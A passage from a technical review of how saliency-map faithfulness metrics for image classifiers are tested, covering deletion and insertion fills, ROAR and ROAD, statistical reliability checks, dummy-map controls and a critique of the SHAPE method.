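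For deletion the proportions were reversed, with 80% of the score coming from images close to the training data. Picard and colleagues take this as a sign that deletion could be reliable if the fill removed information precisely enough. But the images that contribute most of the score may not be the ones that determine the ranking. Suppose deletion gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 and 0 with one map and 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0 with another. The first two values make up at least 80% of each total, but the maps differ only at the third. A low deletion score therefore also depends on the later images, which are less like the training data.

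#### A fill made for one network

A network may not treat a black or grey area as empty, even though people tend to. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50 images containing only fill, it assigned many of them to a class with high confidence. An insertion test with such a fill starts from an image that already contains evidence for some class.

They therefore generate a separate fill for each network. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength $r$ and a phase $\varphi$. They fix the strengths at the dataset's average, which keeps the image's texture roughly natural, and adjust only the phases:

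$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the part of the network that computes the inputs to its last layer. When those inputs are all zero, the class scores depend only on the last layer's constants.

This fill removed more information than the usual ones for the same amount of strangeness. However, each network needs its own fill, and the optimisation may not find the best one. A patch of the fill pasted into a photograph also differs from a whole image of it, because the patch creates new edges and sits next to real content. A better trade-off between removal and strangeness does not show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

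### Breast scans and attention masking

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how a harsh fill can make a test almost useless. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing patches.

The black and white fills had intensities of -10 and 10 on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so both were outside the range of the test scans. A third fill was the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth method, attention masking, uses no fill. Each layer of a vision transformer updates every patch of the picture with information from the others, in proportion to a set of attention weights. Attention masking excludes the chosen patches from this calculation, so the network computes its answer from the remaining patches alone.

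The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
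| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, Grad-CAM is barely better than a random order, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.338 to 0.356 and 0.348 to 0.363). HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, there is a clear difference between Grad-CAM and the random order (0.314 to 0.358 and 0.479 to 0.546).

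The likely reason is that even a small amount of black ruined the prediction, wherever it was placed. These scores are averages over the three classes, so a classifier that gave the same answer for every altered scan would score one third, and all the scores with black fill are close to that.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the method of removal. Their figures support this less well at the top of the ranking, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places but never differ by more than 0.010. The removal method has a larger effect on whether the test can distinguish good maps from random ones at all. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice, and the wide gap it produces between real maps and random orders supports this. But it works only for transformers, and a transformer trained only on complete scans may still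 behave oddly when many patches are missing.

#### Class-specific and class-agnostic methods

The study also found that the deletion test gives class-specific methods an unfair advantage, whatever the fill. The test measures the probability of one class, and a class-specific method such as Grad-CAM explains that class. Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, produces the same map for every class, so it lacks class-specific information.

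To compare the two kinds of method on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the class-specific methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 and Gradient Attention Rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. Both had led Attention Rollout, which scored 0.413, by 0.077. After averaging, Grad-CAM fell behind it and Gradient Attention Rollout led by only 0.004. The scores for Grad-SAM and HiResCAM hardly changed.

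This suggests that much of the lead came from using class information. The evidence is not conclusive, because the averaged versions also used absolute gradients where the originals discard negative values, and this change alone may have harmed Grad-CAM. The classifier was also right on only 57% of the test scans. A ranking should still separate class-specific methods from class-agnostic ones, or at least label them.

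### Retraining the classifier

Training a new classifier on the altered pictures is one way to make them familiar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) calls this ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the mean colour.
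3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Repeat this with five random starts and several shares of removed pixels. A lower accuracy means a better map.

Their strongest argument for retraining comes from removing pixels at random. ResNet50 correctly classifies 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures. When 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, are replaced, its accuracy falls to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reaches 63.53%. The altered pictures evidently still contained most of the information about the class, and the original network failed because it had never seen pictures like them.

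After Hooker and colleagues retrained the networks, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation ranked pixels no better than a random order. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients over noisy copies of a picture, were clearly better than random.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Five runs for each combination of 18 explanation methods, five shares of removed pixels and three datasets require training 1,350 networks. A more serious problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that ROAR scores the maps using newly trained networks instead of the network the maps explain. For the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow. But if we remove the snow from every training picture, a new network can learn to use muzzles and ears. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR tests whether the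 marked pixels hold information about the class that the other pixels lack, which is a property of the data. It can't establish that the marked pixels were necessary for the original classifier's decision.

ROAR also favours maps that mark large connected areas. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing scattered random pixels from photographs of birds with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each picture removed, the retrained accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for rectangles. Neither choice contains any information about the classifier, yet the rectangle gets a much better ROAR score.

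Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps with a Gaussian filter, which improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring a map without access to the network cannot add information about the network, so they conclude that a better score does not prove that a map is more informative. Some of the improvement could still be genuine, since blurring may average out noise and bring the pixel order closer to the true one. The comparison of random pixels and rectangles does not have this ambiguity.

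### Filling from neighbouring pixels

A retrained network can also learn the class from the shape of the removed area. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a black area on the same side, and the network can use that area to answer correctly. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a poor score.

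*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* measures this leak on CIFAR-10's small photographs. For one method's maps, a network that saw only the black-and-white masks, with none of the image's pixels, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on the full photographs. ROAR scores with a fixed fill may therefore depend heavily on what the masks look like.

The paper's remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where removed pixels touch, their values depend on each other, so ROAD solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise the exact averages.

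With this fill, retraining hardly changes the ranking of explanation methods. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rank correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.84, up from 0.15 with a fixed fill. When the least important were removed first, it was 0.94, up from 0.09. ROAD therefore skips retraining and evaluates one explanation method in 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. The rankings from the two removal orders also agreed better, with a correlation of 0.58 instead of 0.01.

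ROAD takes little compute, and because it keeps the original classifier, it is a better basis than ROAR for a claim about that classifier's decisions. But neighbouring pixels can restore a single missing pixel almost perfectly, unlike the inside of a large hole. So if a map's important pixels are scattered, removing them will appear to remove very little information. This may be why blurring the maps also improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues.

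### Painting in a replacement

A diffusion model, which generates realistic images, can paint over the removed area to match the rest of the picture. Blücher and colleagues found that when they removed random superpixels, this fill kept the probability of the original class higher than any other did, which they treat as a sign of reliability. On a vision transformer, it gave results close to those from leaving the removed patches out of the calculation.

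A high probability may also mean that the fill put the evidence back. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with the classifier that relies on snow. If a map correctly marks the snow behind a husky, the diffusion model repaints the marked area with more snow to match what remains. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the faithful map appears to be wrong. If a map marks the animal instead, the model may replace it with snow, adding to the evidence the classifier uses. In another of their examples, a random mask and a structured mask led to nearly the same repainted picture, so the two maps would receive similar deletion scores.

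This is a problem of principle for a causal claim, because an experimenter who wants to know what effect the snow has must be able to change it independently of everything else. Blücher and colleagues draw a related distinction between inpainting and fills chosen without regard to the rest of the picture. Such fills break the connection between removed and remaining pixels, which allows a causal reading. Inpainting preserves that connection, so it shows whether the marked pixels gave the classifier any information that could not be inferred from their surroundings.

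Patches from other photographs avoid this, but they introduce other objects. Blücher and colleagues found that such patches lowered the class probability quickly, and they attribute the drop to the contradictory content.

### Changing every pixel by one

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, replace removal with a change too small to see. They raise or lower every pixel value by 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, choosing the direction that most increases the classifier's error:

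$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right),\qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{255}$$

where $L$ is the error for the correct class. Such tiny, targeted changes are often enough to alter the label. The test then restores the original pixels, most important first, and a map scores well if the class probability recovers quickly. Pictures whose label survives the change are left out.

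Nieradzik and colleagues compared this with the usual scores on five networks and three datasets, which gave 15 rankings for each score. They included two control maps made without using the network, one of random values and one from an edge detector. The random map should rank last and the edge map second to last.

| Score | Edges second to last | Random values last | Average agreement between rankings |
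|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, black | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.236 |
| Insertion, black | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0.353 |
| Insertion, blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.432 |
| Changing pixels by 1 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.466 |

The last column gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The new score is only slightly more consistent than insertion with blur, but it does much better on the controls. Deletion's results on the controls are alarming because random values beat Grad-CAM, averaging 0.302 against 0.310 over all 15 cases (lower is better).

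SmoothGrad ranked first with the new score and plain gradients second. We should expect this because, for such a small change, restoring pixel $i$ reduces the error by about $\epsilon$ times the absolute gradient at that pixel, so a map of absolute gradients is close to the best possible answer. RISE may have a similar advantage on the deletion test.

The causal question has also changed, because the score now measures how sensitive the classifier is to slight changes in a pixel. In the linear model with weights 1 and 3, for example, lowering a feature by 1 reduces the output by 1 or 3 whatever the input is. A region can be necessary for the label even if slight changes to it have no effect.

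### Subtracting deletion from insertion

Blücher and colleagues accept that fills differ and try to make the score less dependent on them. Let $R$ be the average score of random pixel orders, which is the same for deletion and insertion if both use the same fill. Deletion scores cannot fall below 0, so a map can beat random orders by at most $R$ on deletion, and by at most $1-R$ on insertion. A harsh fill makes $R$ small, so deletion can barely separate good maps from random ones, which is roughly what happened with the blacked-out breast scans. A gentle fill makes $R$ large and causes the same problem for insertion.

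Adding the two improvements over random orders removes $R$:

$$(R - \text{deletion}) + (\text{insertion} - R) = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion}$$

They call this the symmetric relevance gain. Across their 40 set-ups, it produced 7 different rankings, while the separate scores produced 17 and 23. The remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

Picard and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet50 with 10 fills and 12 explanation methods, and found the combined score as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues did not include fills that remove enough information. Rankings can also differ in more ways when more methods are compared, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

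In the linear model at the start of this section, insertion minus deletion still depends on the fill. With the zero fill, it is 0.67 if the first feature leads the order and -0.67 if the second does. With the mean fill, these values are swapped. Subtraction cancels the average effect of a fill, but a fill can also change which features matter, and no combination of the two scores corrects for that. The combined score is still useful for reducing variation among similar fills.

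### Choosing and reporting a fill

Any causal claim based on removing pixels should state the numerical value that replaced them and whether the replacement came before or after preprocessing. Many programs subtract the dataset mean from each image during preprocessing, so a value of 0 may mean black if it is inserted before that step and the mean colour if it is inserted after.

No single fill is good enough to settle a ranking, so it is better to use several with different weaknesses and choose them before seeing any results. For a convolutional network, a reasonable set is the mean colour, which creates visible edges; neighbour averages from ROAD, which may leave evidence behind; and patches from other photographs, which add foreign content. For a transformer, attention masking should be one of the options. Values outside the range of real pictures, like the black and white in the breast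 study, are best avoided. Inpainting is suitable only if the question is whether the marked pixels add anything to their surroundings.

Two quick checks can expose a bad fill. The first is to run the classifier on an image that is all fill. If it assigns a high probability to a class, insertion scores for that class will be too high from the start. The second is to include a random pixel order and an edge map in every comparison. If the explanation methods do not clearly beat both, the test with that fill cannot support a ranking.

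Deletion and insertion should use the same fills. The results for each fill should appear separately, because an average can hide a change in the methods' order. Researchers can report that one method leads if it does so with every fill, but should otherwise report that the order depends on the fill. Readers can then look at the results for the fill closest to their intended use.

The report should also state which methods build their maps with the same fill as the test, because this match can raise their scores. Blücher and colleagues measured the effect with Shapley values, in a test that inpainted removed areas from the surrounding pixels. The Shapley values scored 0.47 on insertion minus deletion when computed with the same inpainting and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which removes no pixels, scored 0.35, so the match accounted for only part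 of the lead of the inpainting version over it. RISE's maps and the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues both use black. Repeating the test with other fills would show how much of RISE's lead of 0.014 over LIME depends on the match.

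## Using enough images and checking that metrics agree

Even with a fixed fill, a ranking can depend on which images are in the test. We can test a deletion or insertion score by checking whether it ranks the methods the same way on new images and whether other faithfulness scores agree with it.

### A clear average and an uncertain picture

Suppose method A's insertion score is 0.01 higher than method B's on average, and the difference is normally distributed across images with a standard deviation of 0.10. The number of images then determines how close the measured lead is likely to be to 0.01.

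| Pictures | 95% range of A's measured lead | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.19 to 0.21 | 54% |
| 100 | -0.01 to 0.03 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 to 0.016 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.008 to 0.012 | almost 100% |

With 10,000 pictures, it is beyond reasonable doubt that A has a better average than B. But A beats B on only 54% of individual pictures, and testing more pictures won't change that. The average matters to someone who will use one method on thousands of pictures, while someone who has two conflicting maps of one X-ray needs to know the 54%.

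Real scores show the same contrast. Trędowicz and colleagues tested gradient times input on a vision transformer using ROAD, removing the least important pixels first. The average score was 79.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.4 to 80.7, but the standard deviation across images was 11.9.

The average score and the share of pictures won can favour different methods. If method A beats method B by 0.30 on one picture in ten and loses by 0.02 on the other nine, A leads by 0.012 on average but loses on 90% of pictures.

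Detecting a small lead takes many images. In the example, about 800 images give an 80% chance that the 95% interval for A's lead excludes zero. With the same spread, it would take about 35,000 images to have the same chance of detecting LIME's lead of 0.0015 over Grad-CAM on deletion in the RISE paper.

### Reliability tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists often have no correct answer to compare a test with, so they check whether different raters agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to scores for saliency maps. Each picture acts as a rater that ranks the explanation methods, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the pictures agree:

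$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. With two methods and many pictures, alpha equals $(2w-1)^2$, where $w$ is the share of pictures on which the first method wins. A share of 54% gives an alpha of 0.006. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and to reach 0.65 with two methods, one method must win on 90% of pictures.

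Tomsett and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test images to compare four explanation methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, DeepSHAP (a faster way to approximate Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition (which passes the output back through the network layer by layer). They also included an edge detector as a control.

Two of their scores measure the average drop in class probability as up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels are removed, starting with the most important pixels for one score and the least important for the other. The third is the correlation between each pixel's saliency and the drop when only that pixel is removed. The table shows alpha for each score.

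| Score | Mean colour, four methods | Random colours, four methods | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Every alpha value is well below 0.65. Adding the edge detector raises most of them because its rank is fairly consistent across images, so a report should calculate alpha without the controls. More images would not bring any value up to 0.65, since the 99.9% confidence interval for the highest, 0.48, is 0.46 to 0.50.

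The analogy with raters is limited because raters judge the same person, while every picture is a different problem. One method may be more faithful for pictures with a single object and another for crowded scenes. A low alpha means that we can't predict which map will score better on the next picture, but the average ranking may still be right. Tomsett and colleagues also present their figures, which come from one network, as an illustration rather than a general result.

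Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise alpha by adding partly masked pictures to the classifier's training data and using a training objective that discourages overconfidence. In a deletion test of four perturbation methods on 200 bird photographs, RISE came first on about 60% of pictures with normal training and on over 80% with the new training. Results were mixed on car photographs, where alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one score but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. The retrained network is also a different classifier, with 74% accuracy on birds instead of 77%, so its steadier ranking may not apply to a network already in use.

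### Consistent rankings can still be wrong

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) obtained much higher values of alpha with scores that don't remove any pixels. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a square mosaic, two of them from the target class. Their precision score is the share of a map's positive saliency that falls on those two. Across 10,000 mosaics and eight explanation methods, alpha was 0.71 for ResNet50 and 0.56 for VGG11. On ResNet50, it was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars, but only 0.25 for mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog.

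Another of their scores, sensitivity, is the share of saliency on the target photographs that is positive. For the mountain dogs on ResNet50, its alpha was 0.98, almost perfect agreement. But a map that is positive everywhere gets the best possible sensitivity, whatever the classifier used. One of the four methods compared produces hardly any negative values, so the consistent ranking probably reflects how often each method assigns negative saliency.

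This is a reason to be cautious about a recommendation from Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They suggest a pilot study to find scores with a high alpha, and in their example they discard those below 0.3. This cutoff can remove noisy scores, but it would keep the sensitivity score for the mountain dogs.

A ranking that is consistent on one network may also change on another. Fresz and colleagues found that LIME had the best average precision on ResNet50 but only the fifth best on VGG11.

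### Fourteen metrics and three dummy maps

Dummy maps, made without the classifier, can expose scores that are consistent but wrong. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues) applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummy maps: random values, edges and a bright spot in the centre. The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

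They compared the rankings from each pair of metrics using Kendall's tau. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that two metrics order about three of them differently. Two measures of a map's simplicity gave nearly the same rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 1.00, and so did two measures of its stability under small changes to the image, with correlations of 0.88 to 1.00. But no two faithfulness metrics had a significant correlation in all three settings.

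The fill had a large effect on most of the faithfulness metrics. Stassin and colleagues compared black, white and two random fills on ResNet-50. When they deleted individual pixels, the correlation between rankings from different fills was sometimes below 0.2. When they deleted patches of 14 by 14 pixels, it was always above 0.85. Larger patches may therefore make a deletion ranking less dependent on the fill, but the claim being tested is then about patches instead of pixels.

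Both versions of deletion ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50, and no faithfulness metric consistently placed all three dummies near the bottom. Nieradzik and colleagues similarly found that random values beat Grad-CAM on deletion with black fill. This is probably because random removal damages pixels all over the image, while removal guided by Grad-CAM takes out one region and leaves the rest intact.

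Expecting all three dummies to come last is too strict, however. Photographers tend to put the main object in the middle, so a central spot often covers real evidence. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) measured how well maps locate defects in photographs of industrial products. A central spot scored 0.688 and LIME 0.656, where 0.5 is chance. A method that loses to a central spot has a problem, but the spot's good score does not discredit the test, whereas a high rank for random values would be much stronger evidence against it.

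Different scores also need different dummy maps. Average Drop, another common metric, is the fall in class probability when the picture is multiplied by the map. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. This map only halves the picture's brightness, so the classifier can still recognise the object. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, it scored about as well as real methods on Average Drop but poorly on ROAD.

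Conflicting results remain common in 2026. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes them to inconsistent fills, datasets and thresholds, and uses fixed settings for every comparison. This makes the results comparable, but a badly chosen setting affects every comparison. Comparing maps with regions people marked does not avoid the problem. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, found that those results depend on choices such as whether the reference is a region, an outline, a box or a point.

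### How to compare the methods

1. Run a pilot on about 100 pictures to see how much the difference between two methods varies, and use this to calculate how many pictures the full test needs.
2. Draw pictures at random from every class, and use the same ones for all methods.
3. Add a central spot to the usual controls, random pixel orders and an edge map. Tomsett and colleagues averaged 100 random orders so that the result would not depend on a lucky one.
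4. Subtract one method's score from the other's for each picture. Report the average difference, its 95% interval and the share of pictures on which each method wins.
5. Find out how stable the ranks are by bootstrapping. Draw a new sample of the same size from the tested pictures, allowing repeats, and keep all the scores for each picture together. Rank the methods by their averages, repeat this at least 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each method's ranks. *Manekko* (2026) reports ranks this way for medical imaging models.
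6. Repeat the analysis for each network, and for each class that has enough pictures. Tomsett and colleagues found that maps of frogs generally scored better than those of other classes when the most important pixels went first, and worse when the least important did.

Step 4 uses the difference between the two methods' scores on each picture because a hard picture often lowers both. Suppose A's and B's scores each have a standard deviation of 0.20 across 1,000 pictures. Each average then has an interval of about ±0.012, so the intervals overlap if A leads by 0.01. But if the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.10, the interval for the lead is 0.004 to 0.016, which excludes zero. The overlapping intervals for Grad-CAM and the random order on the blacked-out breast scans therefore don't show whether Grad-CAM was better, because both used the same scans.

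Testing many pairs of methods produces false alarms. If twelve methods were equally good, about three of the 66 pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% level. Holm's correction reduces this risk by sorting the p-values, comparing the smallest with 0.05/66, the next with 0.05/65 and so on, and stopping at the first that is too large. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies this correction to paired bootstrap tests and calls methods "comparable" when the tests find no significant difference between them.

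Such ties can cover a wide range of scores. On 100 pictures of defective products, Danese and colleagues could not distinguish their own method from six others whose average deletion scores ranged from 0.736 to 0.870. Ranking those six would suggest more precision than the data support. A tie doesn't prove that methods are equally good, so the report should include the interval for each difference. If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A clearly beats C, a table of pairs shows this better than a single list.

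The bootstrap also assumes that the images are independent. Danese and colleagues tested 100 image crops from 49 tissue slides, and crops from the same slide are likely to resemble each other. In such cases we should resample whole slides instead of single crops.

Resampling images also does not account for randomness in the explanation methods themselves. Tomsett and colleagues did not check whether scores change when a test is repeated, because their methods always give the same map. RISE and LIME draw random masks, so a comparison that includes them should generate their maps several times.

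### When two scores disagree

If two scores rank the methods differently, the cause may be noise. To check, we can split the images into two random halves and rank the methods on each half. If one score ranks the methods differently on the two halves, we can't learn much from its disagreement with another score. Noise also limits how well two scores can agree. If the correlation between rankings on the two halves is 0.5 for one score and 0.8 for the other, we should expect a correlation of at most about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.63$ between one score's ranking on one half and the other score's ranking on the other half.

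If both scores repeat well but disagree, they may be measuring two real properties. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found that Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most metrics, but DeepSHAP did clearly better on superpixel deletion and on the number of pixels needed to change the label. Averaging the ranks would hide this difference. The researchers suspect that coarse and detailed maps have different strengths, and suggest that necessity and sufficiency might help explain what the metrics measure.

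A repeatable disagreement can also come from the test itself. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, either gradient times input or DeepSHAP ranked highest, depending on what replaced the pixels. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input ranked last. Chance can't explain this difference with 10,000 images. Some disagreement between necessity and sufficiency is expected, but Tomsett and colleagues identified two further causes.

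The first is that edge-like maps give low saliency to areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. The second concerns negative saliency, which gradient times input and DeepSHAP assign to pixels that count against the class. Removing those pixels first should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could barely rise on those. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or less, these methods did better than random removal orders.

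#### Correlations across pictures

A correlation between two scores can be misleading if it is computed across pictures instead of methods. For DeepSHAP, Tomsett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 across pictures between the drop in class probability when the most important pixels are removed first and the drop when the least important are removed first. A good map should produce a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second, so this correlation doesn't show that the tests agree about the map's quality. Some pictures probably lose their class probability easily whichever pixels are removed, which would explain the correlation.

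Gevaert and colleagues also correlated scores across images and concluded that testing one removal order is enough. Their correlations don't justify that conclusion for ranking methods, because two scores can be correlated across images and still rank the methods differently. Stassin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the methods' average scores.

#### Agreement between similar tests

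For models that read documents, *DocXEval* (2026) found strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics, while two others did not correlate with the rest. The agreement among the five is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them mask parts of the input and record the change in output. If the model reacts strangely to masked inputs, these metrics can all produce the same wrong ranking.

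## Testing the scores with a map that people cannot read

Another way to test a score is to apply it to a map that ought to score badly. Random values and edge maps can serve as such tests, but they don't depend on the classifier. In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury and colleagues used maps that depend on the classifier but look meaningless to people. These maps beat Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion, and Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that the scores were misleading.

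### How SHAPE makes its maps

Their method is called SHAPE, short for "SHifted Adversaries using Pixel Elimination", and it turns RISE around. RISE gives a pixel the average class probability over random masks that keep it. SHAPE gives it the average drop in probability over random masks that remove it:

$$N(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(I) - f(I \odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda)=0\big]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the class probability for the original picture and $f(I \odot M)$ is the probability for the masked one. Chowdhury and colleagues say that RISE's values measure sufficiency and SHAPE's measure necessity.

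They draw masks as RISE does, on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, but keep each cell with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, so about five of the 49 cells stay visible on average. They use 6,000 masks and three networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet50, ResNet101 and VGG16).

The name refers to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call SHAPE's maps adversarial because the maps score well but, in their view, explain nothing to a person. Researchers have tuned other maps to score well, but nobody tuned SHAPE to do so.

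### The scores

The table shows their average scores on randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. Higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion.

| Network and score | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | RISE | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, insertion | 0.684 | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| ResNet50, deletion | 0.223 | 0.209 | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| ResNet101, insertion | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.788 | 0.844 |
| ResNet101, deletion | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
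| VGG16, insertion | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.755 | 0.731 |
| VGG16, deletion | 0.118 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.101 |

SHAPE beats Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in all six rows. It beats RISE in three, clearly on ResNet101 but by only 0.002 on ResNet50 insertion.

The paper doesn't report confidence intervals, the number of pictures or the fill, so we can't tell which of these gaps would appear again if the test were repeated. Two of the scores also look odd. The first is Grad-CAM's deletion score on ResNet50, which is 0.223 here but 0.123 in the RISE paper. Grad-CAM's other three scores on ResNet50 and VGG16 are all within 0.01 of the RISE paper's, and a different sample of pictures would probably have changed those too. Against 0.123, SHAPE would still lead, but by 0.019 instead of 0.119. The second is RISE's deletion score of 0.150 on ResNet101, which is much worse than its deletion scores on the other two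 networks and accounts for most of SHAPE's largest lead over RISE on deletion.

SHAPE's advantage is larger in the pictures that Chowdhury and colleagues discuss in detail than it is on average. For a photograph of a rooster, SHAPE's deletion score is 77% lower than Grad-CAM's and its insertion score is almost 50% higher. The largest average differences are 53% for deletion and 23% for insertion.

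#### A missing control

The comparison with Grad-CAM on deletion would mean more if the table included a random order, because random values have beaten Grad-CAM on that score before. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports a deletion score of 0.13 for a random mask on ResNet-18, which equalled one version of the paper's own method and beat another that scored 0.21. SHAPE's maps are scattered, as a random mask is, so part of its lead over Grad-CAM on deletion may come from the scatter.

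A method is less likely to score well by accident on insertion than on deletion. *EvalAttAI* (2023) compared several methods with random orders and found that Grad-CAM was significantly worse than random on deletion but the only method significantly better than random on insertion. SHAPE beat Grad-CAM on insertion with all three networks, which is better evidence that its maps contain information about the classifier.

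### Were the scores fooled?

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that SHAPE's maps score as well as those of the best methods even though people can't understand them, and that an explanation must be understandable to increase trust in a network. They conclude that researchers can't rely on deletion and insertion scores alone and that people must assess explanations until better scores exist.

The claim that people can't understand the maps has the weakest evidence, because it rests on the researchers' own inspection and not on a user study. They knew which method had made each map, and they had reason to hope that SHAPE's would look bad. A fairer test would show people maps from all four methods without saying which method made each one.

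Their examples are also hard to follow. They discuss maps for "boxer", "bull mastiff" and "doormat" and call only the first understandable, but the caption of the same figure lists "bull mastiff", "tiger cat" and "tabby", with network probabilities of 38.42%, 9.41% and 4.97%. A map for a class at 5% may look confusing under any method, because the classifier detected little evidence for that class.

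Even if people cannot read the maps, the conclusion depends on what the scores are meant to measure. Chowdhury and colleagues write that SHAPE is faithful to the model and meets the mathematical criteria for a valid explanation. If so, a high faithfulness score is correct. The score would be wrong only if SHAPE were unfaithful, and the paper offers no evidence of that. The argument works only against someone who treats a high score as a sign that people will understand the map.

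Petsiuk and colleagues made no such claim. They designed deletion and insertion to keep people out of the evaluation, because a network may use cues that people don't find intuitive, such as grass when recognising cows.

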